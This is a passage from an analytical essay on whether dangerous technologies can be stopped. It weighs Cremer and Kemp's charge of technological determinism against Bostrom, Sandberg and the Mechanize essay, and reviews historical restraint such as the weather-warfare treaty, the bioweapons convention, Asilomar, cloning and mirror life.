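However, the condition is only a limited help to the defence, because it makes an exception only for a world in which research as a whole effectively ceases. The exception does not cover stopping one technology while the rest of science continues. As long as research continues, Bostrom expects people to reach even the capabilities they have neglected, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made the direct one very easy. As a claim about the very long run, the conjecture is therefore quite close to what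 the critics take it to be. But it sets no dates, so it is compatible with a ban that lasts for centuries.

Bostrom's 2002 claim about the nearer future rests instead on political facts, namely many independent powers and little surveillance. Sandberg reasons similarly when he predicts that somebody will sooner or later develop deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to make, regardless of the law. But he adds that this "does not assume technological autonomy". He assumes only that a system of many separate people is hard to steer deliberately and that large groups always contain some outliers.

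This view is better described as pessimism about politics than as determinism. Cremer and Kemp come close to saying this when they write that a less determinist view of technology, and less pessimism about political change, would open up many other interventions. The distinction matters because people can change political conditions. It also makes the complaint in the fifth step harder to dismiss, because if politics is the obstacle to bans, a field concerned with these risks should put much more of its effort into politics.

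Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a source for the view that stopping dangerous technologies is outright impossible. By their own account, the paper proposes worldwide surveillance and preventive policing to protect civilisation from destructive technologies. They find this proposal appalling, but Bostrom clearly believes that people could control what others do with technology if they were willing to accept the political consequences.

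Ord says that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, which is weaker than "infeasible", the word Cremer and Kemp use when they cite him. They can fairly criticize his emphasis, since he mentions slowing and halting as things that could help and then recommends something else. That is a real gap in a book with so much influence on policy, but it is not evidence that he thinks technology develops by its own logic.

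The charge of determinism fits the later work on DTD least well. The abstract of *Risk-sensitive innovation* lists halting a technology among the options. Sandberg calls technology "fundamentally choosable" even if the conjecture is true, because inventors could combine parts in so many ways that somebody always has to choose which to explore. He still prefers to speed up protective technologies, but he bases this preference on the mixed record of past attempts at control, and one may disagree with his reading of that record.

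The evidence about the wider community is thin. Cremer and Kemp say that many effective altruists disregard the control of technology because they think it intractable, citing a single forum post. They also say that the techno-utopian approach resembles the "Californian Ideology", Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron's 1995 name for the outlook of Silicon Valley, which included technological determinism. The resemblance, even if real, is little evidence of what Bostrom or Ord believes.

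### The dispute over the burden of proof

The reader who complained on the effective altruism forum that the paper contained no case for DTD also objected more broadly that Cremer and Kemp had several times merely asserted that a case existed, with one or two citations, instead of arguing the point. According to this reader, phrases such as "it is unclear why" let them skip over counterarguments that supporters of DTD had already made.

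Cremer answered that there were arguments for DTD, some of which people had discussed on the forum, but that the paper's point was that no peer-reviewed evidence justified making DTD a cornerstone of existential risk policy. She said that she and Kemp had taken no position on DTD or degrowth and wanted people to read the paper rather like a research agenda. She called answering every hypothetical counterargument an incredibly high bar, and said nobody had held the field's own key texts to it. The reader replied that the request was for the paper to answer any counterarguments at all, especially the most obvious ones, and that pointing out unanswered questions and mistaken assumptions is how one argues against something.

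The reader was right on that last point. A paper that says its opponents' strategy may rest on a discredited theory has taken a side, and it should have spent at least a paragraph on the best case for that strategy. It could have given Bostrom's own reason, that a single breach of some bans could be fatal, in one sentence. But Cremer was right about the literature. When Sandbrink and colleagues announced their preprint in 2022, they wrote that people had already discussed the concept fairly widely, but "within a limited community". Some forum posts are good, but they are a poor basis for advice to governments.

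People who recommend a policy should normally show that it beats the alternatives, so supporters of DTD should have compared it with bans. Cremer and Kemp should have made that comparison too, because they do more than ask for evidence. They call outright bans and moratoriums "the simpler approach" and say it is empirically dubious to think that people cannot halt or delay dangerous technologies. They cite a treaty against weather warfare and a few cases that fit poorly with the idea that competition drives technology, such as the steam engines that displaced more efficient water mills. These examples are enough to cast doubt on the claim that people can never halt or delay dangerous technologies, but they don't show whether a ban on a particular technology would work.

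In the 2024 book version, Cremer and Kemp kept the passages on determinism and DTD almost word for word, including the note on biology and AI. The main addition is a list of highlights at the beginning, where they count the apparent determinism among the tradition's methodological limitations. They still say that nobody has fully explained or defended why DTD should be more tractable or effective than a ban. They do not cite the preprint by Sandbrink and colleagues, which had been public since October 2022. It might not have satisfied them, but it was the most direct attempt yet to supply what they said was missing.

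## Why technology is thought to be unstoppable

Cremer and Kemp doubt that dangerous technologies are unstoppable, but they spend little time explaining why others think they are. The usual reasons are that research will eventually reach every important capability, that competition forces rivals to adopt whatever makes them stronger, that several people tend to make the same invention independently, and that trying to stop a technology is a poor use of effort. None of these reasons quite supports the claim that people will develop any feasible and useful technology regardless of what anyone decides.

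### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He presents this as a bolder version of the expectation that people will in the long run obtain most of these capabilities if technology keeps developing on a broad front. The weaker version allows exceptions, which matters a great deal to someone who wants to prevent just one technology.

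The conjecture is about capabilities, and people can often get the same capability from different technologies. Nuclear reactors, for example, are one way to get plentiful electricity without carbon emissions. If everyone gave up reactors forever but got the same electricity from solar panels and batteries, the conjecture would still be true.

Bostrom expects that as research continues, even neglected capabilities will become so easy to reach that somebody will make the small effort still needed. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that somebody will make that effort. Better tools make an attempt more likely to succeed, but a ban can make people less likely to try, and Bostrom's conjecture doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

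Saying that somebody will "eventually" develop a technology rules out little. Suppose, using arbitrary numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance that somebody develops a certain weapon. The average wait is then ten years, and the chance of development within fifty years is 99.5%. If a ban cuts the yearly chance to 0.5%, the average wait rises to 200 years and the chance within fifty years falls to 22%. Both cases fit the conjecture, because somebody almost certainly develops the weapon given unlimited time, but most people would consider the world with the ban much safer.

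If the ban also became more effective, so that the yearly chance of someone developing the weapon started at 0.5% and shrank by a fiftieth each year, the chance that nobody ever developed it would be 78%. Bostrom expects the yearly chance to rise instead, because general progress makes everything easier. To prevent a technology permanently, governments would have to improve enforcement faster than science improved the tools for evading it. That would be hard, though enforcers can use new technology too.

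Someone who cites the conjecture to show that a ban is futile must therefore also assume that delay is worthless. Supporters of DTD can't consistently assume this, because their own proposal works by changing when technologies are developed.

### Competition between rivals

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later wrote about DTD with Sandbrink and colleagues, defended a form of technological determinism in 2015. He complained that scholars mostly use the term to dismiss claims they dislike, and instead treated it as a family of claims worth studying. Some concern autonomy, or how far technology develops without anyone steering it, while others concern how far technology shapes society once it exists. A person can accept one kind and reject the other. For example, someone might think that nobody could have prevented the car but that cities could still choose how much to rebuild for it.

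Dafoe calls his proposed mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Societies compete, and a technology that makes one of them stronger or richer puts pressure on the rest. Those that refuse it may lose wars or markets to those that adopt it, or change their minds and copy them. Over time, competition makes refusal harder, even if nobody wanted that result. Dafoe's argument gives some support to Cremer and Kemp's suspicion, because he also co-wrote the main academic account of DTD.

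But Dafoe thinks that determinists and constructivists, who explain technology by people's interests and choices, can each be right in different circumstances, depending most prominently on the scale of analysis. The pressure to adopt a decisive weapon may be overwhelming over several centuries and across whole continents, but a funder's decision can settle whether anyone does the work over ten years in a handful of laboratories. A gap of a few years between a danger and its defence belongs to the smaller scale, where Dafoe's theory leaves much more to choice.

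Competition also gives rivals a reason to make agreements. Suppose two states are deciding whether to build a dangerous technology. A state that builds it alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10, but if both build it, the gains and losses cancel out. Each state that builds it also creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100, an expected loss of 5 each. The table shows the result for one state and, for simplicity, adds the two risks together when both build.

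| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State refrains | 0 | −15 |
| State builds | 5 | −10 |

The state is better off by 5 if it builds, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both build and end up at −10 when they could have had 0. From the outside, the technology looks unstoppable. But a penalty of more than 5 for building would make refraining the better choice whatever the rival does, if somebody could detect violations and impose it. The weakest step in the argument from competition is therefore the assumption that rivals can't set up such a penalty. Whether they can depends on the technology and on politics.

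If the chance of catastrophe from each builder were above 10%, the states in this example wouldn't need a penalty to deter them, because any state that believed the estimate would expect to lose by building. So competition is most dangerous when governments underestimate a risk or expect others to bear it.

Competition doesn't create much pressure to develop technologies that offer little military or economic advantage. It also doesn't explain why a small group would build a cheap weapon for ideological reasons. That worry rests on Sandberg's assumption that large groups always contain some outliers.

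### Independent discovery

The third argument is that inventions do not depend on particular inventors. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to *Progression of the Inevitable*, the two sociologists found these cases in scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, although nobody can know it in advance.

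Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, takes the idea further. He quotes a passage about the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. The invention seems an obvious step once railways and electric motors exist. He reasons that if such cases are common, replaying history should produce very similar inventions in a very similar order.

The sociologist Robert Merton went furthest. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed in 1961 that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries that several people make independently. On this view, a discovery made by only one person is an exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. This is good evidence that keeping a discovery quiet may only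 delay it.

Merton's own account is less deterministic than this sounds. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, writes that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem, because of social needs or developments within science. A ban can't do much about knowledge that already exists, but it can greatly reduce the number of people working on the problem by cutting off their money, their equipment and their chance to publish. If too few investigators work on the problem, Merton's theory gives no reason to expect the discovery.

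The lists also cannot show how common multiples are unless one also knows how many inventions had a single inventor. Nobody can list the inventions that were possible but never made, and those cases matter most here. A technology that governments or scientists suppressed early would probably not appear in anyone's notebooks.

Selection can also make multiples look less common than they are. Once one scientist publishes, others usually drop the problem, so many discoveries that would have been multiples look like the work of one person. Ogburn and Thomas thought that further research could extend their list considerably, according to the online magazine Heleo. Even so, a high share of multiples among the inventions that people did make would not show how often people could have prevented an invention.

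The lists do show that individual inventors are replaceable. Suppose five teams are working on a technology and each independently has an even chance of succeeding within ten years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If one team gives up on principle, the chance falls only to 94%. If four give up, it falls to 50%, and if all five do, it falls to zero. Because the teams' chances are independent, each team that stops lowers the overall chance by more than the one before, so a coordinated halt is valuable even though one team's refusal achieves very little.

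### Whether stopping a technology is worth the effort

A person can accept all these objections and still think that campaigning for bans is a waste of time. Effective altruists call a problem tractable if extra work on it achieves a lot. They argue that money and talent are scarce, that an attempt to stop a technology will probably fail, and that the same resources would reduce risk more if they went into protective technologies.

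This argument is about what one more dollar or one more year of work would achieve, so it is compatible with a long history of successful bans. It also does not support the claim that technology is unstoppable, because extra effort can be a poor use of resources even when some efforts succeed.

The argument's weakest step is the comparison between the two uses of resources, which requires estimates of both. In the earlier model of the gap, getting protection three years sooner removed 10.4 of the 18.1 percentage points of risk, and a permanent halt removed all of them. If both efforts need the same resources, a campaign for a halt is the better choice when its chance of success is more than about 58% of the research programme's. For example, a campaign with a 6% chance of success would be better than a programme with a 10% chance.

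Bans compare even better when the technology is more dangerous. With a hazard of 0.5 a year, protection three years sooner removes 29 of the 92 percentage points of risk, so the campaign needs less than a third of the programme's chance of success to match it. A campaign that fails to win a permanent halt may still win a useful delay. A campaign for a halt could easily have a hundredth of the programme's chance, in which case the tractability argument would be right, but the argument's supporters would have to show this separately for each technology.

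Tractability also depends on who is acting. A small foundation can pay for vaccine research but can't sign a treaty, while a powerful government can do both. Bostrom's remark that much depends on who "we" are applies here too. Advice that is sensible for the foundation could be badly wrong for the government, particularly if foundations fund the government's advisers.

The belief that technology is unstoppable may also help make itself true. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses another of Merton's ideas, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If customers believe that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, if everyone who might support a ban expects it to fail, nobody works for it and it fails. Such a failure is weak evidence about what would have happened if people had tried.

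### The claim that AI's future is already written

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that technological progress can be delayed but not stopped. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone now chooses, and they conclude that AI systems able to replace workers entirely are inevitable. They think the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

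Much of their evidence consists of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person, such as the process for smelting aluminium that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered in 1886. They add that societies with no contact developed similar things, such as the irrigation, currency and bureaucracies that both the Aztecs and the Spanish had. They also infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. The earlier lack of computing power helps explain why nobody trained such a model much sooner, but not why anyone was willing to pay to train one.

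Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim as the essay goes on. They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because substitutes work about as well and cost little more, and cloning because it would take decades or centuries to provide a competitive advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, though it may be possible to delay such a technology or regulate its use.

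These concessions leave plenty of room for DTD. If delay is possible, people can use the time to build defences. And if a technology is easy to restrict when good substitutes exist, developing a substitute early makes a later ban more realistic. The rest of the essay's claim depends mostly on the argument from competition, which has the same weakness. A nation that gave up AI alone might well fall far behind, as Barnett and colleagues say, but that doesn't show that several nations couldn't hold back together.

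The company has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. He compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. The inconsistency is more one of tone than of logic, because someone can believe that a thing will happen anyway and still want it sooner, or want to profit from it. Barnett and colleagues openly say they want it sooner because they expect huge benefits, including medical cures. But if their engineers can change when it happens, other people's decisions can change that too.

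Drago has a commercial interest of his own, since he co-founded a company that builds AI systems meant to work on behalf of individual users. His better arguments are historical. A society can know a technology and hardly use it, as the peoples of Mesoamerica did when they put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. OpenAI began as a non-profit with wealthy donors who expected no financial return, which shows that choices affect timing and that profit alone does not explain why advanced AI came when it did. Neither example shows that people could have prevented advanced AI altogether.

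He also calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because its defenders can always decide afterwards that an abandoned technology was not decisively useful. The criticism is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues do name criteria that someone could apply in advance (the speed and size of the advantage and the lack of substitutes), but they apply them to cases whose outcome they already know. A proper test would require someone to rate technologies on these criteria without knowing which ones people had abandoned, and then compare the ratings with what happened.

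Drago proposes developing AI that assists workers and can compete as a substitute for AI that replaces them. Barnett and colleagues think this can't last, because a tool that needs a human operator is limited by the number of operators, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. According to the Mechanize essay's account of nuclear power, a substitute makes it easy to restrict a technology only if the substitute is nearly as good and nearly as cheap. Nobody has yet shown that AI that assists workers meets this condition.

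*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technodeterminist, accepts that economic forces largely determine what societies look like. It answers the stream comparison by pointing out that a great deal of water sits in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, some of it frozen for over a million years. It also compares British colonies that would probably have become independent sooner or later. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Few people would say that this difference didn't matter, even though all three countries became independent. However, the writer also expects people to die if slower progress holds back technologies such as self-driving cars.

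Some critics regard talk of inevitability mainly as a way of gaining power. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, observes that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it, and says this role brings them investment and helps them avoid regulation. He may be right about the effect, but people who benefit from a claim can still be correct, and some of those who expect superintelligence soon have nothing to sell. His observation is a reason to check the argument for inevitability carefully, as is Cremer and Kemp's suspicion that people find a technology inevitable because they want it.

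### Determinism about AI's effects

Scenarios of how AI will affect society can also be deterministic. Jedlička criticises those in which people gradually lose control to AI as companies and governments hand over more work and decisions to it. He singles out two 2025 papers, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. In both, he says, each harm reinforces the others and almost nothing counteracts them. He finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and expects conflict and collective action to change the course of events. The forces he names include mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, differences between political regimes, and reactance, which is people's tendency to resist when they feel someone is taking away their freedom.

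Jedlička also thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, which he calls a social singularity. This is a useful correction to forecasts that assume the public won't react. But opposition can fail, and fear of a rival's AI can speed up development as easily as slow it down. He gives no probabilities for any of this, so his argument suggests that more outcomes are possible but doesn't show that the future is safer. The scenarios he criticises may also work partly as warnings, which come true only if people ignore them.

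Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, use "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will transform society by overcoming every obstacle. They attribute it to many heads of AI companies and also to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor et al. consider AI transformative but think people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found faster ways to test drugs.

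In Dafoe's terms, this is mainly a rejection of the claim that technology shapes society by itself. It has much less bearing on whether anyone can stop the technology from arriving. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient instead of relying only on aligned models and restricted access. They grant that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

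Slow institutions also protect people better against some dangers than others. If a hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system, people have time to notice its faults, but the delay doesn't slow a terrorist who uses a widely available model to design a pathogen. Dangers of that kind depend on who can get the capability and whether defences are ready. Although Kapoor and colleagues explicitly reject determinism, their views on both points are close to those of DTD's supporters.

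## What happened when technologies were restrained

One good counterexample would refute the strict claim that technological progress is unstoppable. But a long list of abandoned technologies proves little unless the technologies worked and somebody badly wanted them, because people also abandon things that fail or that nobody needs. It also matters what stopped each technology and how long the restraint lasted.

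### Weather weapons

Cremer and Kemp's main example of successful restraint is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply routes. A few years later, governments agreed on the ENMOD Convention, a treaty against the hostile use of techniques that alter the environment. Cremer and Kemp write that the treaty "seems to have successfully curtailed further research into the area", citing James Fleming's history, *The pathological history of weather and climate modification* (2006).

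Fleming's history shows that the military wanted to control the weather. In 1946 researchers at General Electric discovered that dry ice could turn the very cold water droplets in a cloud into ice, and soon afterwards they found that silver iodide could too. The company feared lawsuits over side effects, so it transferred the research to the military. General George Kenney, head of the Strategic Air Command, expected the first nation that could control rainfall to dominate the globe. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force secretly flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions to slow traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, at a cost of about $3.6 million a year.

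It is much less clear that the seeding worked. *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, a 1974 press report, gives the Pentagon's estimate that the seeding raised local rainfall by up to 30%. Fleming writes that nobody has demonstrated a reliable, controllable way to modify the weather. The National Research Council reached nearly the same conclusion in *Critical Issues in Weather Modification Research* (2003), though it recognised a few successes, such as clearing cold fog from airports.

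ENMOD also came into force too late to end the operation, in October 1978. A newspaper columnist had exposed the cloud seeding in March 1971, and in July 1972 the US government had renounced hostile climate modification, even if it later proved feasible. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, such techniques played no major role in military planning at the time.

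ENMOD also does not prohibit research. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) explains that the ban covers only hostile uses that damage another member state and have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. The negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season. The treaty also gives its members a right to exchange information about peaceful uses. According to Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War*, a 1972 US Senate resolution would have prohibited research on weather warfare as well. *A Sleeping Giant*, a legal study, argues that ENMOD could in future apply more broadly than it has so far.

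Research did decline at about the right time for the treaty to be the cause. *The fall of the science of weather modification by cloud seeding* (Cotton and Pielke, 2007) reports that US federal funding peaked in the mid-1970s at nearly $19 million a year, was falling appreciably by 1980 and was down to $12 million by 1985. Fleming mentions the loss of funding but doesn't attribute it to the treaty. The National Research Council blames a lack of demonstrable success, extravagant claims, unrealistic expectations, environmental concerns, and economic and legal factors, and doesn't mention ENMOD. *The Rise and Fall of Federal Weather Modification Policy* puts much of the blame on federal policy decisions that began in the late 1960s, before anyone had drafted the treaty.

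Peaceful cloud seeding never stopped. The National Research Council counted active programmes in more than 24 countries. *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that nine American states were using cloud seeding, although its benefits remained unproven. GAO later reported that agencies in nine states were spending or planning to spend at least $20 million on it in 2024.

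Critics of this example argue that technical failure and weak incentives explain the outcome just as well as the treaty does. The history Cremer and Kemp cite mostly supports this objection. Incentives were strong in the early Cold War, when generals expected to control the weather, but weakened as results disappointed. Still, in 1972 the United States renounced even techniques that might work one day. Governments may find it easiest to give up a weapon while it is still useless, and the promise could matter if the weapon later improves.

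Sandberg describes another early ban that is a slightly better test. In 1995 governments agreed on a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people. The Red Cross believed that production and proliferation were imminent, so feasibility was not the obstacle. The protocol has wide support and has lasted three decades, but it took away little that armies badly wanted. Interest in such weapons seems to have been low, and armies have since developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors.

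### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are a much harder test, because they worked and at least one great power wanted them. By the 1960s the United States had tested them in the field and was producing them. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value for a country with nuclear weapons and worried that cheap germ weapons would help weaker states. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but provides for no inspections.

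The Soviet Union was one of the three sponsors of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme at about the time the treaty came into force. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian enterprise. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

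The Soviet programme is strong evidence for part of Bostrom's pessimism. A ban without inspections failed to stop a determined state for nearly twenty years, and the dangerous work continued in laboratories that outsiders find hard to distinguish from vaccine plants. A footnote in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* names the programme as the best example of a government secretly doing what others widely condemn.

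The same history is a problem for the argument from competition. The two superpowers had similar abilities and were each other's main rival, yet one gave up these weapons and the other built more of them. If the competitive pressure Dafoe describes had decided the matter, both should have built them. The Americans gave them up partly because they didn't know how much the Soviets were doing and partly because they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but the Soviets had nuclear weapons too. The difference came largely from decisions that people in each government could have made differently.

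The convention still had some success. Most countries have never tried to build biological weapons, and no state has openly relied on them since. Sandberg thinks that a strong taboo and general political agreement have limited their spread so far, but that the risk may be growing. He thinks chemical weapons, which an inspection organisation monitors, are under fairly effective control, although states and a few individuals have still acquired and used them.

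### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. The technology clearly worked, and ambitious laboratories wanted to use it. But some biologists worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on some of these experiments.

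Scientists appear to have kept to the pause. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter safety rules for experiments judged riskier, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 American doctors could prescribe human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

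Nobody at Asilomar was trying to stop the technology, though this would count as a failure if they had been. The moratorium gave scientists time to work out protections, one of which was itself a technology. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss led the development of a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that could barely survive outside the laboratory, and it was ready by 1976. This is close to what supporters of DTD recommend, which is a short delay to the risky work followed soon by a safety technology.

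Several conditions made the pause easy. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the scientists asking for restraint were themselves leaders in the field, and public funders could enforce the later rules. No large industry yet depended on the results. The pause also delayed the participants' work by only seven months, so the episode doesn't show that they would have accepted a pause of ten years. The hazard turned out to be small, so the delay may not have prevented any harm.

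### Cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many countries soon banned human reproductive cloning, the creation of a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost three decades later, there is no credible evidence that anyone has done it. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, which suggests that cloning a human may well be feasible. However, the experiments needed dozens of surrogate mothers to produce two healthy infants.

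The restraint on human cloning has lasted longer than many others, but laws may have had little to do with it. Sandberg attributes it to very low demand. Infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation or a donor, so few people have a reason to risk having a badly damaged child. A few people did want to try, and a group called Clonaid claimed a cloned birth in 2002 but offered no proof. Cloning shows that a probably feasible technology can go unused for decades, but the claim that technology is unstoppable concerns technologies that people find useful.

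Editing an embryo's genes in a way the child can pass on is more attractive, because it might prevent inherited disease. Researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap and precise editing method, in 2012. At a summit in 2015, leading scientists agreed that using edited embryos for a pregnancy would be irresponsible until they had resolved the safety questions and society broadly approved. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

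He Jiankui needed only a small team and a willing clinic, which supports Sandberg's point that large groups always contain some outliers. But the response to his experiment also mattered. By the end of 2025, no other scientist had publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby, and the only further birth was a third child from He's own experiment. If one breach had ended the restraint, others would probably have followed within those seven years. The restraint may not last, since American start-ups such as Preventive and Manhattan Genomics were by then openly working on embryo editing.

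Restraint is also easier here because a substitute exists. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease can have clinics test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so relatively few would need gene editing. Embryo selection would be a poorer substitute for someone who wanted only to enhance a child's abilities, so restraint would be harder to maintain if enhancement became practical.

A breach by one scientist directly harmed at most three children. An engineered pathogen could harm millions, so one known breach in several years would be an unacceptable record for restraints on engineering pathogens.

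### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things are asymmetrical, like a left or right hand, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would have all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then infect people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems with few natural enemies. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders make clear they won't support the work, unless compelling evidence shows that the bacteria would not be dangerous.

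Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells themselves and gave up that goal. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risk and which earlier steps, if any, should also be off limits. Scientists disagree somewhat about this because individual mirror-image molecules might make useful drugs that the body breaks down more slowly. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a mirror organism.

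The warning came earlier in a technology's development than almost any other attempt at restraint. Few careers and no profitable products depend on mirror bacteria, and drug makers can pursue the main expected benefit more safely. These conditions favor restraint, but they also mean that mirror life can't yet count as evidence against the unstoppability claim. Nobody has been able to make a mirror bacterium in the two years since the warning, so restraint won't be tested until a small laboratory could make one.

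### Surveys of restraint

Individual cases leave open how common restraint is. Two projects have looked for more examples, and neither took a random sample of technologies.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes the method as brainstorming, asking people, searching related writing and then choosing a promising example to study. The list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three cases that the group has investigated and a longer set that are only plausible, including airships and genetically engineered people.

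Three technologies that have been restrained are geoengineering to cool the planet, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but climate scientists and campaigners have effectively blocked much of the research. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety regulation in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but none took place until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

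According to AI Impacts, the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is that those who could have acted would have received little of the money. A country that got 1% of a $1 trillion benefit from geoengineering would gain $10 billion, which might only just cover the cost of doing it alone. Similarly, a vaccine maker would have captured little of the value of ending the pandemic sooner.

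Nuclear power shows how restraint can reinforce itself. Plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced construction and small-scale experiments, so engineers learned less about building plants cheaply and safely. This complicates Bostrom's expectation that general progress will make neglected capabilities easy to obtain, because some capabilities need practice that restrictions on use can prevent.

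Geoengineering also shows that restraint can weaken quickly when it depends on opinion within a small profession. According to AI Impacts, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Outdoor experiments have remained rare, so the opposition still had some effect.

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes dozens of technologies that were delayed or abandoned, and elsewhere he put his working list at about 160 candidate cases. They include an early Soviet version of the internet, nuclear-powered aircraft and the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. Maas says in a forum version of the essay (*The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*)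 that many of the cases need further analysis, and he doesn't conclude that restraint is easy.

A few of Maas's examples are poor evidence of restraint. He writes that treaties ended the weather programmes of the Vietnam era, but the Air Force stopped its cloud seeding years before the ENMOD treaty existed. He explains the decline of early electric cars in the United States by a preference for petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, a commenter on the forum version, finds this explanation far too weak and points out that the energy density of batteries rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Maas also lists Project West Ford, an American plan to reflect radio signals off a ring of copper needles in orbit. The United States launched the needles in 1963, and satellites then did the job better.

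Sandberg's best case is probably nuclear weapons. Governments undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 national programmes and abandoned most of them, even though the weapons worked and gave their owners an obvious advantage. He attributes much of this to political pressure, helped by the difficulty of obtaining the materials and key components. But governments only limited which countries had the bomb, and those that kept it have enough weapons to cause a catastrophe.

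Sandberg's own survey is shorter, but it includes failures. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for the ban. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed because people could easily copy code. Sandberg also casts doubt on two popular success stories, China's historical bans on sea trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, because historians dispute how complete they were and what they achieved.

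He concludes from these examples that bans tend to work when the technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities, incentives are strong, and many parties are involved. Research and commerce are easier to stop than the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually obey the law. None of the bans he examined was completely effective.

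### Attempts to pause or limit AI

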